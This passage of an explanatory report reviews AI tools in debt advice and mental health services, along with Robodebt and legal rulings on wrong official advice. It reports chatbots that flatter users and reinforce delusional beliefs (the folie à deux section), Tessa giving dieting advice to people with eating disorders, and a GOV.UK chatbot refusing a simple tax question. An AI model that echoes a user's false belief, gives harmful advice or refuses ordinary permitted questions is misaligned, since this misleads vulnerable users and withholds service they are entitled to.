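Language models did better at explaining financial terms. In a separate pilot, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote definitions that FCA staff mostly rated as accurate, and the best versions lowered the reading age from 14–16 to 9–10. This could help someone who can't follow a letter from a lender. But some examples presented a possible outcome as certain, such as a lender seizing the car after a borrower defaults on a car loan, which might lead a frightened borrower to hand over a car she could have kept.

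### AI in public debt and pension services

Public and charitable debt services have mostly given AI to their staff rather than directly to clients. Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, worked with the government on a decision-support tool called Caddy. An adviser types a question, Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources, and a supervisor checks it before the adviser sees it. Stanford Law School describes rules under which clients always speak to a person.

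DSIT's *Caddy* reports early results from a randomised trial. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the answers without changes, and the whole process took about four minutes. The other 20% needed changes, which is a good reason to keep the supervisors. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times more likely to resolve a client's problem. The higher resolution rate is promising, because resolving problems matters more than saving time. But DSIT doesn't give the number of advisers or the resolution rate without Caddy, so the rate could have risen from 10% to 15%, for example, or from 50% to 75%.

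The Money and Pensions Service, a public body that provides free guidance through its MoneyHelper service, has funded other work on AI in debt advice. One grant went to the charity that runs National Debtline, a free helpline. After a call, its advisers send a letter explaining what the client should do next. These letters tend to be long and generic, so the charity built a tool that drafts a personalised one from the call transcript.

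Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, reports that two pilots produced more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send, and another 47% needed no more than two or three minutes of editing. Up to 8%, or about 40 letters in 500, needed more work. Advisers are well placed to catch mistakes because they took part in the call. The letters also list the next steps in order of priority, which the woman with £300 needs. The charity has not yet tested whether clients who receive the letters are more likely to act.

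The Money and Pensions Service also funded a study of whether people in debt could safely use generative AI on their own. The Money Advice Liaison Group, a debt-sector body, carried it out with Wyser, an AI company. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) reports the study's conclusion that services can't introduce such tools without strong safeguards, because so many clients are vulnerable and their problems are complex. Wyser's chief executive sees a role for carefully designed self-service tools for some clients and for software that cuts advisers' paperwork.

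There seems to be no published evaluation of a public pension guidance service that uses AI, but people are already getting pension answers from other AI tools. The pension provider PensionBee noted a 10% fall in visits to MoneyHelper's website over six months as Google showed more AI summaries, according to mallowstreet's *AI has started replacing pensions guidance, provider says*. The summaries may not have caused the whole fall, and people who got a correct answer from one lost nothing by skipping the website, but others may miss a service they need. When Which? asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, instead of MoneyHelper.

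## Trials and case reports from mental health support

Mental health services use chatbots to guide people into treatment, to support them while they wait, and to replace human helpers. A chatbot that does one of these jobs well may still be unsafe in another. For example, it can help someone fill in a referral form without assessing how ill she is, but it has to assess that if it replaces a helpline volunteer.

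Many of these people would get no help without a chatbot. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a World Health Organization survey in which between 35.5% and 50.3% of people with serious mental illness in high-income countries had received no treatment in the previous year.

### Guiding people into treatment

NHS Talking Therapies is England's public programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression. People can refer themselves, and most referrals now come through online forms. Limbic Access, a chatbot made by the British company Limbic, guides people through the referral on a service's website. It checks whether they are eligible, asks standard questions about their symptoms and attaches the answers to the referral, according to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*.

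A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* by Johanna Habicht and colleagues, covering nearly 130,000 patients, compared services that had introduced the chatbot with services that had not. Referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and 6% at those without it, according to *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, a post by Limbic's own team.

The gains were larger among people who often miss out on treatment. Referrals rose by 29% for ethnic minorities as a whole, with rises of 40% for Black patients and 39% for Asian patients. They rose by 179% for non-binary people, though a percentage that large can come from small numbers. For example, an increase from 10 people to 28 would be 180%.

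Users' comments suggested two reasons: they didn't have to talk to a person, and the questions helped them recognise that they needed treatment. The first reason may apply to any online form. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender minority patients also liked referring themselves because it was anonymous.

Limbic staff carried out the study, which did not randomly assign services to use the chatbot. A service that buys new software may also be advertising more or hiring staff, which could also affect referrals. But the referral figures came from a public NHS dataset, so other researchers can check them.

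Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, welcomed the results in a commentary. She warned, however, that the chatbot still misses people who can't or won't refer themselves online, and that these people are often poorer or more severely ill (Wigmore, *City academic authors Nature Medicine article*).

NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, was more cautious about the evidence in a newer official review, *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). On 24 July 2025, it conditionally approved Limbic Access and a similar tool from the company Wysa. NICE's *Recommendations* gives the companies three years to collect better evidence, including on whether the tools improve clinical assessments.

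Most of the evidence came from the companies or from studies written mainly by people connected with them, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*. No data compared Wysa's tool with ordinary referral. The companies reported that their tools saved 12.7 to 21 minutes per assessment, but NICE considers the net saving uncertain.

The tools are cheap enough that a tiny benefit would justify them. NICE calculated that if they saved no time, each referral would need to produce only 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years, where one such year is a year in full health. That is about two and a half hours. At £20,000 per year of full health, it is worth

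0.0003 × £20,000 = £6

This covers only the licence, not training or safety checks.

The committee had little evidence on what happens to people whom the tools send elsewhere. Its clinical experts objected to turning anyone away without a clinical assessment, and the companies replied that their tools don't exclude people automatically. People experiencing domestic violence may be afraid to type what is happening to them. NICE judged the risk low, partly because people can still refer themselves in other ways.

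A service that gets more referrals also needs more therapists. Suppose it can treat 1,060 people a year and the chatbot brings in 1,150. After a year, 90 extra people are waiting, which adds about a month to the wait.

### Support during the wait

An app might help people in that queue. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) tested Wysa's self-help app on people referred to Talking Therapies in London. The app combines a chatbot with exercises and videos from a fixed library. The researchers randomly assigned two thirds of participants to get the app, and everyone continued to receive normal care.

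The trial needed 480 people, but the researchers randomised 76 and had final results for 46. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, scores fell by 2.62 points with the app and 2.59 without it. After adjustment for starting scores, the plausible range for the app's effect ran from 2.8 points better to 3.4 points worse. The researchers had defined 2 points as a meaningful difference, so the trial can't rule out either a meaningful benefit or a meaningful harm.

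The trial also provides little evidence about using the app while waiting for treatment. Both groups averaged nearly six NHS therapy sessions during the 12 weeks, so many participants had the app in addition to treatment.

Of the 30 people who were given the app and had final results, 12 never used it. The researchers interviewed four participants, who all found the chatbot repetitive but considered the app trustworthy, partly because it came through the NHS. Their comments suggest that an official label can increase trust, but four people are too few to show its effect.

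The trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, yet the app still flagged suicidal language from one user. Four users asked for urgent help through the app. Staff reviewed the alerts, and the users received details of where to get help. Screening people at the start doesn't remove the need for someone to respond later.

Limbic ran a larger trial of another app, Limbic Care, which uses language models to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app or a digital workbook with the same lessons. No clinician was involved in either group's treatment. The averages over six weeks were:

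| | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes used | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in anxiety score (out of 21) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in depression score (out of 27) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

People used the app for nearly four times as long as the workbook but did not recover any faster. An agency that judged them by usage would have bought the app, although a workbook costs almost nothing to copy. Anxiety improved more among participants who tried the app's guided therapy sessions, but they chose those sessions themselves and may have been more motivated.

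The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that either product worked. Depression scores fell by about a quarter among people who used the workbook, although they read it for only 16 minutes on average. Many of them would probably have improved anyway, since people tend to join such studies when they feel worse than usual.

Limbic Care might help more when used alongside a therapist. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* describes its use in five NHS services, where patients completed exercises between group sessions under a clinician's supervision. That study was observational, so a randomised trial in the same setting would be valuable.

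### Therapy without a therapist

The most encouraging trial of a chatbot as therapist tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained on examples of good therapeutic practice. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment (2025)* reports that they recruited 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They randomly assigned 106 participants to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

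Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of eating disorders, significantly more than in the control group.

These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any recovery that would have happened without Therabot. Dartmouth gives no equivalent percentages for the waiting-list group. It describes the improvements as comparable to those from outpatient therapy, but the trial assigned no participants to a therapist.

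The trial also had unusually close supervision. Its senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. A company blog, *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, says staff had to step in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct medical advice that Therabot should not have given.

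Participants used Therabot for about six hours each, so staff intervened roughly once every 23 hours of use. At the same rate, staff at a public service with 100,000 users would have to intervene about 26,000 times in eight weeks. Jacobson's co-author Michael Heinz says no such chatbot is ready to work on its own in mental health.

A specialised chatbot may not be much better than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 people to a therapy app, to ChatGPT or to no help for three weeks. They report the results as Cohen's *d*, which is

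d = (average with the chatbot − average without it) / standard deviation

Both chatbots lowered PHQ-9 depression scores compared with no help, by 0.47 for the therapy app and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or a second measure of depression, and their results did not differ significantly from each other.

Nobody reported a safety incident, but only 104 people used a chatbot, so the true rate could still be almost 3%. The trial also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, and McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves. The evidence on safety therefore largely omits the people most likely to receive a dangerous reply.

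Pooled trials show similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds an average effect on depression of 0.40 standard deviations, or about 2 points on the PHQ-9 if scores vary as much as they did in the Wysa trial. The effect on anxiety was close to zero.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found that, among adolescents and young adults, chatbots that choose from existing answers had the most reliable effect on depression. Chatbots that write new answers showed a potentially large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

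Limbic has also compared its software with human therapists. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which 227 people had one typed session with a language model, the same model plus Limbic's clinical software, or one of six licensed therapists. Raters who didn't know who had written the replies scored the model with Limbic's software highest. The result is impressive as a test of technique, but high ratings for the replies don't prove that patients got better. The therapists also couldn't see or hear their clients, because the sessions were typed.

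### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, promoted a chatbot called Tessa while closing its helpline. Tessa then gave dieting advice to people who asked it about eating disorders. NEDA is not a government body, but a public service that bought a chatbot from a supplier could make the same mistakes.

Tessa began as a research chatbot that psychologists built to help prevent eating disorders. Every answer came from a limited set that they had written in advance. According to a WIRED article in the AI Incident Database, a 2021 study found that such a chatbot could reduce women's concerns about their weight and shape, and might prevent some eating disorders. NEDA began offering Tessa in February 2022.

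The company Cass ran the software. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. After that, Tessa could write sentences that no psychologist had read. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), a copy of NPR's report, says that Rauws claimed NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about it.

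NEDA had received an earlier warning in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, sent it screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass removed the wording. Rauws said the wording came from Tessa's script, not from generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original research, denied that her team had written it. Rauws also described a second complaint, in early 2023, about the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

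On 31 March 2023 Thompson told the helpline's volunteers that NEDA would close the helpline and make more use of Tessa. The helpline had run for more than 20 years and served tens of thousands of people a year. Thompson later said that the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant to suggest that Tessa could offer the same human connection.

In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon recommended losing weight, with a weekly target and a daily calorie limit. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, even if it might sound ordinary to most people. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a week after its plan to replace the helpline staff became public (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder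 Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*).

No one could have predicted this from the 2021 study, because it tested a chatbot with fixed answers and Cass later let Tessa write its own. The study also tested whether the chatbot could help prevent eating disorders, while the helpline served people who might already be ill, so even the original Tessa would have needed a new trial before taking over any of the helpline's work.

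Maxwell was testing the chatbot and recognised the danger. NPR does not identify anyone whose illness got worse because of Tessa, but people with eating disorders often hide them, so some harm may have gone unreported. Closing the helpline also harmed anyone who wanted to talk to a person.

Generative AI may still be suitable for this group. Users at risk of eating disorders improved with Therabot, which also wrote its own answers, but a researcher was watching every message. To avoid NEDA's situation, a public body could require its supplier to announce every software change early enough to allow new tests.

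### Replies to people in crisis

Researchers can simulate users to test dangerous conversations without exposing patients to them. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which people had come to serious harm after using chatbots. They wrote 2,160 variations involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and varied the user's age, sex and income. In each, the user's condition got worse over several stages.

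The study tested four models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It classified 53% of the replies as helpful, 10% as neutral and 37% as harmful. In some of the most dangerous scenarios, certain models gave harmful replies more than 70% of the time.

The 37% is not the rate that ordinary users would see, because the researchers designed the conversations to go wrong. The simulated users also appear to have followed a set path towards crisis, so even an excellent reply could not calm them. The judge rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so it could have rated a reasonable reply as harmful, or missed one that was harmful only because of what the user had already revealed.

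The comparisons between groups are still useful because they show that disadvantaged groups did not always get worse replies. Models tended to do worse with elderly users, but better with people on low and middle incomes than with people on high incomes.

Many apps check for signs of crisis and then show a helpline number. Therabot put a button on the screen, and Limbic Care redirects users to crisis services. This can help someone who states plainly that she is thinking of suicide. It is less likely to help someone whose beliefs become a little stranger with every conversation, because no single message triggers the response.

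### How a false belief could grow

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a way in which such beliefs could develop. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The proposed loop works as follows:

1. Someone tells a chatbot that her colleagues may be plotting against her.
2. The chatbot has learned from human ratings that people like agreement, so it takes her fear seriously and adds reasons for it.
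3. She hears what sounds like an independent, well-informed opinion and becomes more certain.
4. Her next message is more certain too. The chatbot writes its reply from the whole conversation, so it agrees more strongly.

Companionship can make this worse, because if she comes to see the chatbot as a friend, she may spend less time with people who would question the belief. In the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single supportive conversation made people surer that they were right in a quarrel. This supports the third step, though a quarrel is very different from a delusion.

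A simple model, which is not from Dohnány and colleagues, shows why the loop could affect some people much more than others. Let x₀ be the log-odds of her belief at the start, w the weight she gives the chatbot's replies, and s the chatbot's stance, which is 1 if it agrees and −1 if it disagrees. If each exchange changes the belief in proportion to its strength, then after n exchanges

xₙ = x₀ × (1 + w × s)ⁿ

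Suppose she starts out 62% sure. After ten exchanges, her certainty would be:

| | Less weight on replies (w = 0.1) | More weight on replies (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot agrees | 79% | 96% |
| Chatbot disagrees | 54% | 51% |

A fairly small difference in how much people rely on the replies determines whether they end up strongly suspicious or nearly certain. People with psychosis may be at greater risk because they tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. The bottom row is probably too optimistic for them, because people with a fixed delusion resist contrary evidence. They could also close the chat and open a more agreeable one.

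Dohnány and colleagues tested part of their idea in 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee whose level of paranoia varied, and another played a chatbot with one of six attitudes, from curious to paranoid. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the model can amplify a false belief in a conversation, but not that a person would respond the same way.

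### What case reports can prove

A case report with a full transcript can prove that a chatbot encouraged a delusion. It can also show when the person's beliefs changed and whether anyone else challenged them. But it can't show how often this happens, and it can rarely show that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot.

Coincidence alone would produce many alarming cases. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in 2025. If one person in 5,000 develops a psychotic illness each year, about 140,000 of those users would do so even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of them would talk to it about their delusions.

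Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night because she is already ill. Or isolation might lead to both heavy use and illness. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies linking heavy use with loneliness and dependence, mainly among the most isolated users, but this link doesn't show which came first.

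The evidence that AI contributed to a person's illness is stronger if they had no earlier symptoms, became ill only after long conversations with it, improved after stopping and relapsed after starting again. Even then, treatment or sleep might explain the recovery. Two of the paper's authors have seen similar patterns in patients at British clinics who were developing psychosis or mania. This makes the reports harder to dismiss but doesn't show how common the problem is.

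Many things usually contribute to a suicide, so judging a chatbot's role in one requires particular care. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe reports of teenagers who told chatbots about suicidal thoughts and received sympathy but were not directed to professional help. The transcripts can show that a chatbot missed a chance to involve another person, but not whether the teenager would have lived if it had done so. The same difficulty arises with deaths linked to false welfare debts.

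Developers can fix an obvious fault without first establishing what caused the harm. Character.AI added suicide prevention features after a lawsuit, and OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic after reports of psychosis. Researchers could learn more from such changes if companies first introduced them for randomly chosen users, then compared how many people with and without the changes later needed urgent help.

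### A tool for peer workers

PeerCoPilot keeps a person in the conversation because it is a decision-support tool for *peer workers*, who have experienced mental illness or addiction and now help others with their health, housing and money. Mo, Raman and colleagues (*PeerCoPilot*, 2025) built it with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, an organisation that serves more than 10,000 people.

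The worker types a client's situation into PeerCoPilot, for example that he is 19, has no identity documents and lives in temporary housing. The tool suggests goals, follow-up questions and local services. It takes the services from a list of more than 1,300 that peer workers have checked. To assess benefits, GPT-4 picks out facts such as age, income and savings, and ordinary formulas apply the official rules to them. This means the language model doesn't have to supply the income limit, though it can still pick out the wrong income.

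Nine peer workers and six clients tried PeerCoPilot and a general model, GPT-4o mini, on invented cases. All nine workers said they would use PeerCoPilot. Six preferred its goals and questions. Four thought it recommended better services, and one preferred the general model's. A separate check of the services that each tool recommended found:

| | PeerCoPilot | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Gave contact details | 100% | 56% |
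| Gave a bad link | 0% | 11% |
| Usefulness in a health case (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Usefulness in a housing case (out of 5) | 3.7 | 4.4 |

PeerCoPilot did worse on housing because its list contained too few housing services. This gap is serious because clients often lack stable housing, but the organisation can fix it by adding services to the list, without waiting for a better model.

A peer worker may know that a client is afraid of a particular shelter or can't read the form it requires, and can change the plan before the client acts on it. The worker is less likely to notice a wrong answer about benefits, as the trial with caseworkers in Los Angeles showed. PeerCoPilot's developers could test whether peer workers catch such errors by planting a few in practice cases.

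Five to ten peer workers were using the tool when Mo and colleagues wrote their paper. In a small pilot, it cut the time needed to write a plan by 10%. The researchers intend to test it with more workers and clients, but have not yet measured whether the plans help more clients find housing or receive benefits.

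## Inquiries and court rulings on official error

Journalists who tested government chatbots found bad answers but no named victims. Official inquiries into older automated systems have found very large numbers of victims, partly because those systems sent people bills, which investigators can count. Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best documented cases of an automated official message leading people to pay money they did not owe.

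### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Services Australia, the agency that pays those benefits, says it ran from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019. The programme used simple automation, not modern AI. A computer compared the income benefit recipients had reported with the tax office's totals. If the two differed and nobody explained why, the agency could spread the tax office's figure evenly over the year and recalculate the benefit from that.

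Suppose a woman works for the first half of an Australian tax year, from July to December, then starts a university course and claims a student benefit from January to June. She earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights, when she claims nothing, and truthfully reports earning nothing in the other 13.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
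| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Under a simplified version of the rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. Averaging therefore produces

false debt = 13 × 0.50 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525

She was entitled to all of the money and had reported everything correctly. Peter Whiteford, who studied income averaging for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

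Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Someone who was on benefits all year and earned A$300 in every second fortnight should have had her benefit cut by A$75 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$975 in total. Her average is A$150 a fortnight, so the calculation would show no debt even if she had reported none of her earnings. Across all recipients, missed overpayments and false debts might partly cancel out in the agency's accounts, but the student would still have a false bill.

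### Why so few people could correct it

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme delivered its report in July 2023. Officials had assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called this "an extraordinary assumption" in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group. Averaging by itself could not prove a debt, let alone the misconduct needed to justify a penalty. According to the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the evidence showed very little welfare fraud.

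In practice, people had to prove that they did not owe the money. The scheme covered benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job she had left five years earlier. Finding them would be a nuisance for a well-organised person whose old employer was still in business, but could be impossible for someone who was ill or had moved house several times.

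Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some people could not respond at all because of disability, disadvantage or distress. If they did not explain the difference in their income, the agency could average their income, so the people most likely to receive a false bill were often the least able to challenge it. Markers on some people's files should have kept them out of the scheme or got them extra help, but staff applied them inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed.

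A tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous appeals, but the agency kept using it for everyone else. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The same month, it conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had raised against Deanna Amato from averaged income was unlawful. In 2020 it decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

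A chatbot's wrong answer could do similar damage if people can't check it, but Robodebt is weak evidence about how often people would act on such an answer. Robodebt letters demanded money, and debt collectors could follow, so they put much more pressure on people than a chatbot's answer does.

### The cost and the compensation

A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

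The royal commission also found that the scheme had resulted in at least three known suicides and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. The commission had hundreds of public submissions and heard from the mothers of two of the men who died. This is much more evidence than press reports of a single case, though any finding about why someone died by suicide involves judgement.

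A much larger figure that circulated on social media is misleading. Between July 2016 and October 2018, 2,030 people died after receiving a letter connected with the scheme. McCutchan's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* explains that no recorded evidence shows the scheme caused those deaths. Some of the recipients would have died during that time anyway. To estimate any extra deaths, researchers would need the death rate among similar people who got no letter.

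The known deaths should have led to a review of the whole robodebt scheme. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* quotes the commission's finding that the deaths may have prompted internal reviews of the particular cases, but never a substantive review of the system. An agency that treats each complaint about its chatbot as a separate case could similarly miss an error that the cases share.

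Compensation has taken years. A class action led to a first settlement, under which people received about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Lawyers for the claimants appealed in 2024, arguing that further evidence showed the settlement was unfair. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) puts the total cost of the second settlement at A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation plus legal and administrative costs.

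The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers administering the scheme expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on income averaging alone. Information Age puts total compensation at A$587 million. That would be about A$1,360 for each of the 433,000 people, although not all of them will be paid.

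People had to register by 15 May 2026 to get a share of the second settlement. This is a weakness because someone too ill or distressed to answer the original letters may also have missed the notice about compensation. The agency had the records it used to calculate the debts, so it could perhaps have paid a basic sum without asking anyone to apply.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings over weeks in which the person had not earned them. It sent out questionnaires, some to online accounts that people no longer checked, and could issue a fraud finding against anyone who didn't reply in time. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount. The agency reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had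 decided on its own and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

The Dutch tax office used a machine learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The model gave each claim a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed claims with high scores but, as with the child welfare scores in Allegheny County, did not learn what had raised the scores. The software did not cancel benefits itself. Much of the financial damage came from a harsh reading of the law, under which a small mistake could cost parents a whole year's benefit. Over several years, the loss was often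 tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for using nationality data unlawfully. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

Software that looks for debts and fraud can worsen the harm from bad advice. If a chatbot tells a SNAP claimant that she needn't report a gift from her brother, a data-matching system may later find the deposit and flag her failure to report it as suspicious. The second system would have no record that she had asked unless someone had kept the conversation.

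### When an official gives the wrong rule

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered who should bear the loss when official advice is wrong. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a federal disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. In 1986 he had the chance to earn extra money as a school bus driver, so he asked a Navy personnel office about the limit. Staff described the old rule, which Congress had changed four years earlier, and gave him an out-of-date form. He took the extra work, exceeded the current limit and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

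The court ruled against Richmond. Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can pay out money only if a law authorises it, and no law authorised a pension for someone who had earned that much. An official's mistake could not change this, even though Richmond had asked the right question and relied on the answer in good faith.

The majority also argued that if wrong advice bound the government, agencies would protect themselves by giving less advice. Most people would then lose a free service that is usually right. Agencies can be over-cautious. The GOV.UK chatbot, for example, refused to answer a simple question about inheritance tax.

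But the ruling leaves the whole loss with someone who had no good way to prevent it, and the agency that made the mistake has less financial reason to improve. A government could avoid both problems by passing a law that sets up a compensation fund. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot answers a million questions and its mistakes cost 200 people $4,000 each. Compensating them would cost $800,000, or 80 cents per question. The fund would have to guard against false claims, but the cost of a few serious errors could be small compared with what the service saves.

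Without such a law, an American would find it hard to recover the money by suing the federal government for negligence. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but excludes those arising from misrepresentation.

### When a company gives the wrong rule

Jake Moffatt had more success against an airline. After his grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about its reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

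In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had lost money by relying on an inaccurate answer from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

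The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision does not bind other courts, but it should worry any agency that expects links to protect it when its chatbot is wrong.

The two cases are not directly comparable, because Air Canada could pay Moffatt out of its own money, while Richmond wanted a pension payment that Congress had not authorised. Still, the results are hard to justify to the people affected. Richmond, a disabled pensioner, lost thousands of dollars despite taking at least as much care as Moffatt, who recovered a few hundred from the airline.

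### Relying on guidance in Britain

British law gives people who rely on wrong official advice somewhat more protection than the Richmond ruling does. HMRC normally has to collect the tax that the law requires, even if its staff gave the wrong advice. But courts can hold HMRC to what it said if doing otherwise would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. Lawyers call this protection a *legitimate expectation*.

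The courts set strict conditions for holding the tax authority to its advice. In a 1990 case brought by MFK Underwriting Agents, the High Court held that a taxpayer who asks for a ruling must disclose all the relevant facts, and that the authority's answer must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". In the 2011 Gaines-Cooper case, the Supreme Court accepted that a published booklet could bind HMRC, but the taxpayers lost because the booklet did not clearly promise the treatment they wanted.

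Someone who relied on a chatbot would struggle to meet these conditions. She may not have known which facts to mention, and the chatbot may not have prompted her for them. A notice that its answers can be wrong is also a qualification. There appears to be no British ruling on whether a chatbot's answer can bind HMRC, but a user with a short, general reply would have a weak case.

In the UK, a taxpayer who followed official guidance can argue that she took reasonable care, which may spare her a penalty, although she would normally still owe the tax. For example, a landlord who misunderstood the GOV.UK chatbot's incomplete answer and underpaid by £200 would probably have to pay the £200 but might not be fined. US law similarly cancels tax penalties caused by wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave adequate information. However, it refers to advice from an "officer or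 employee" of the tax agency, which a chatbot is not.

The Department for Work and Pensions can generally recover overpayments of Universal Credit even when its own mistakes caused them, though it can choose not to, and a court can sometimes intervene. In a 2023 case brought by a claimant known as K, the High Court found it unlawful to recover such an overpayment after officials had assured her that she was entitled to the money. K could show what officials had told her. A chatbot user might need similar proof, so agencies should let people save a dated copy of the conversation. Asking the chatbot the same question again may not produce the same answer, as reporters found with New York's MyCity chatbot.

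### What a disclaimer does

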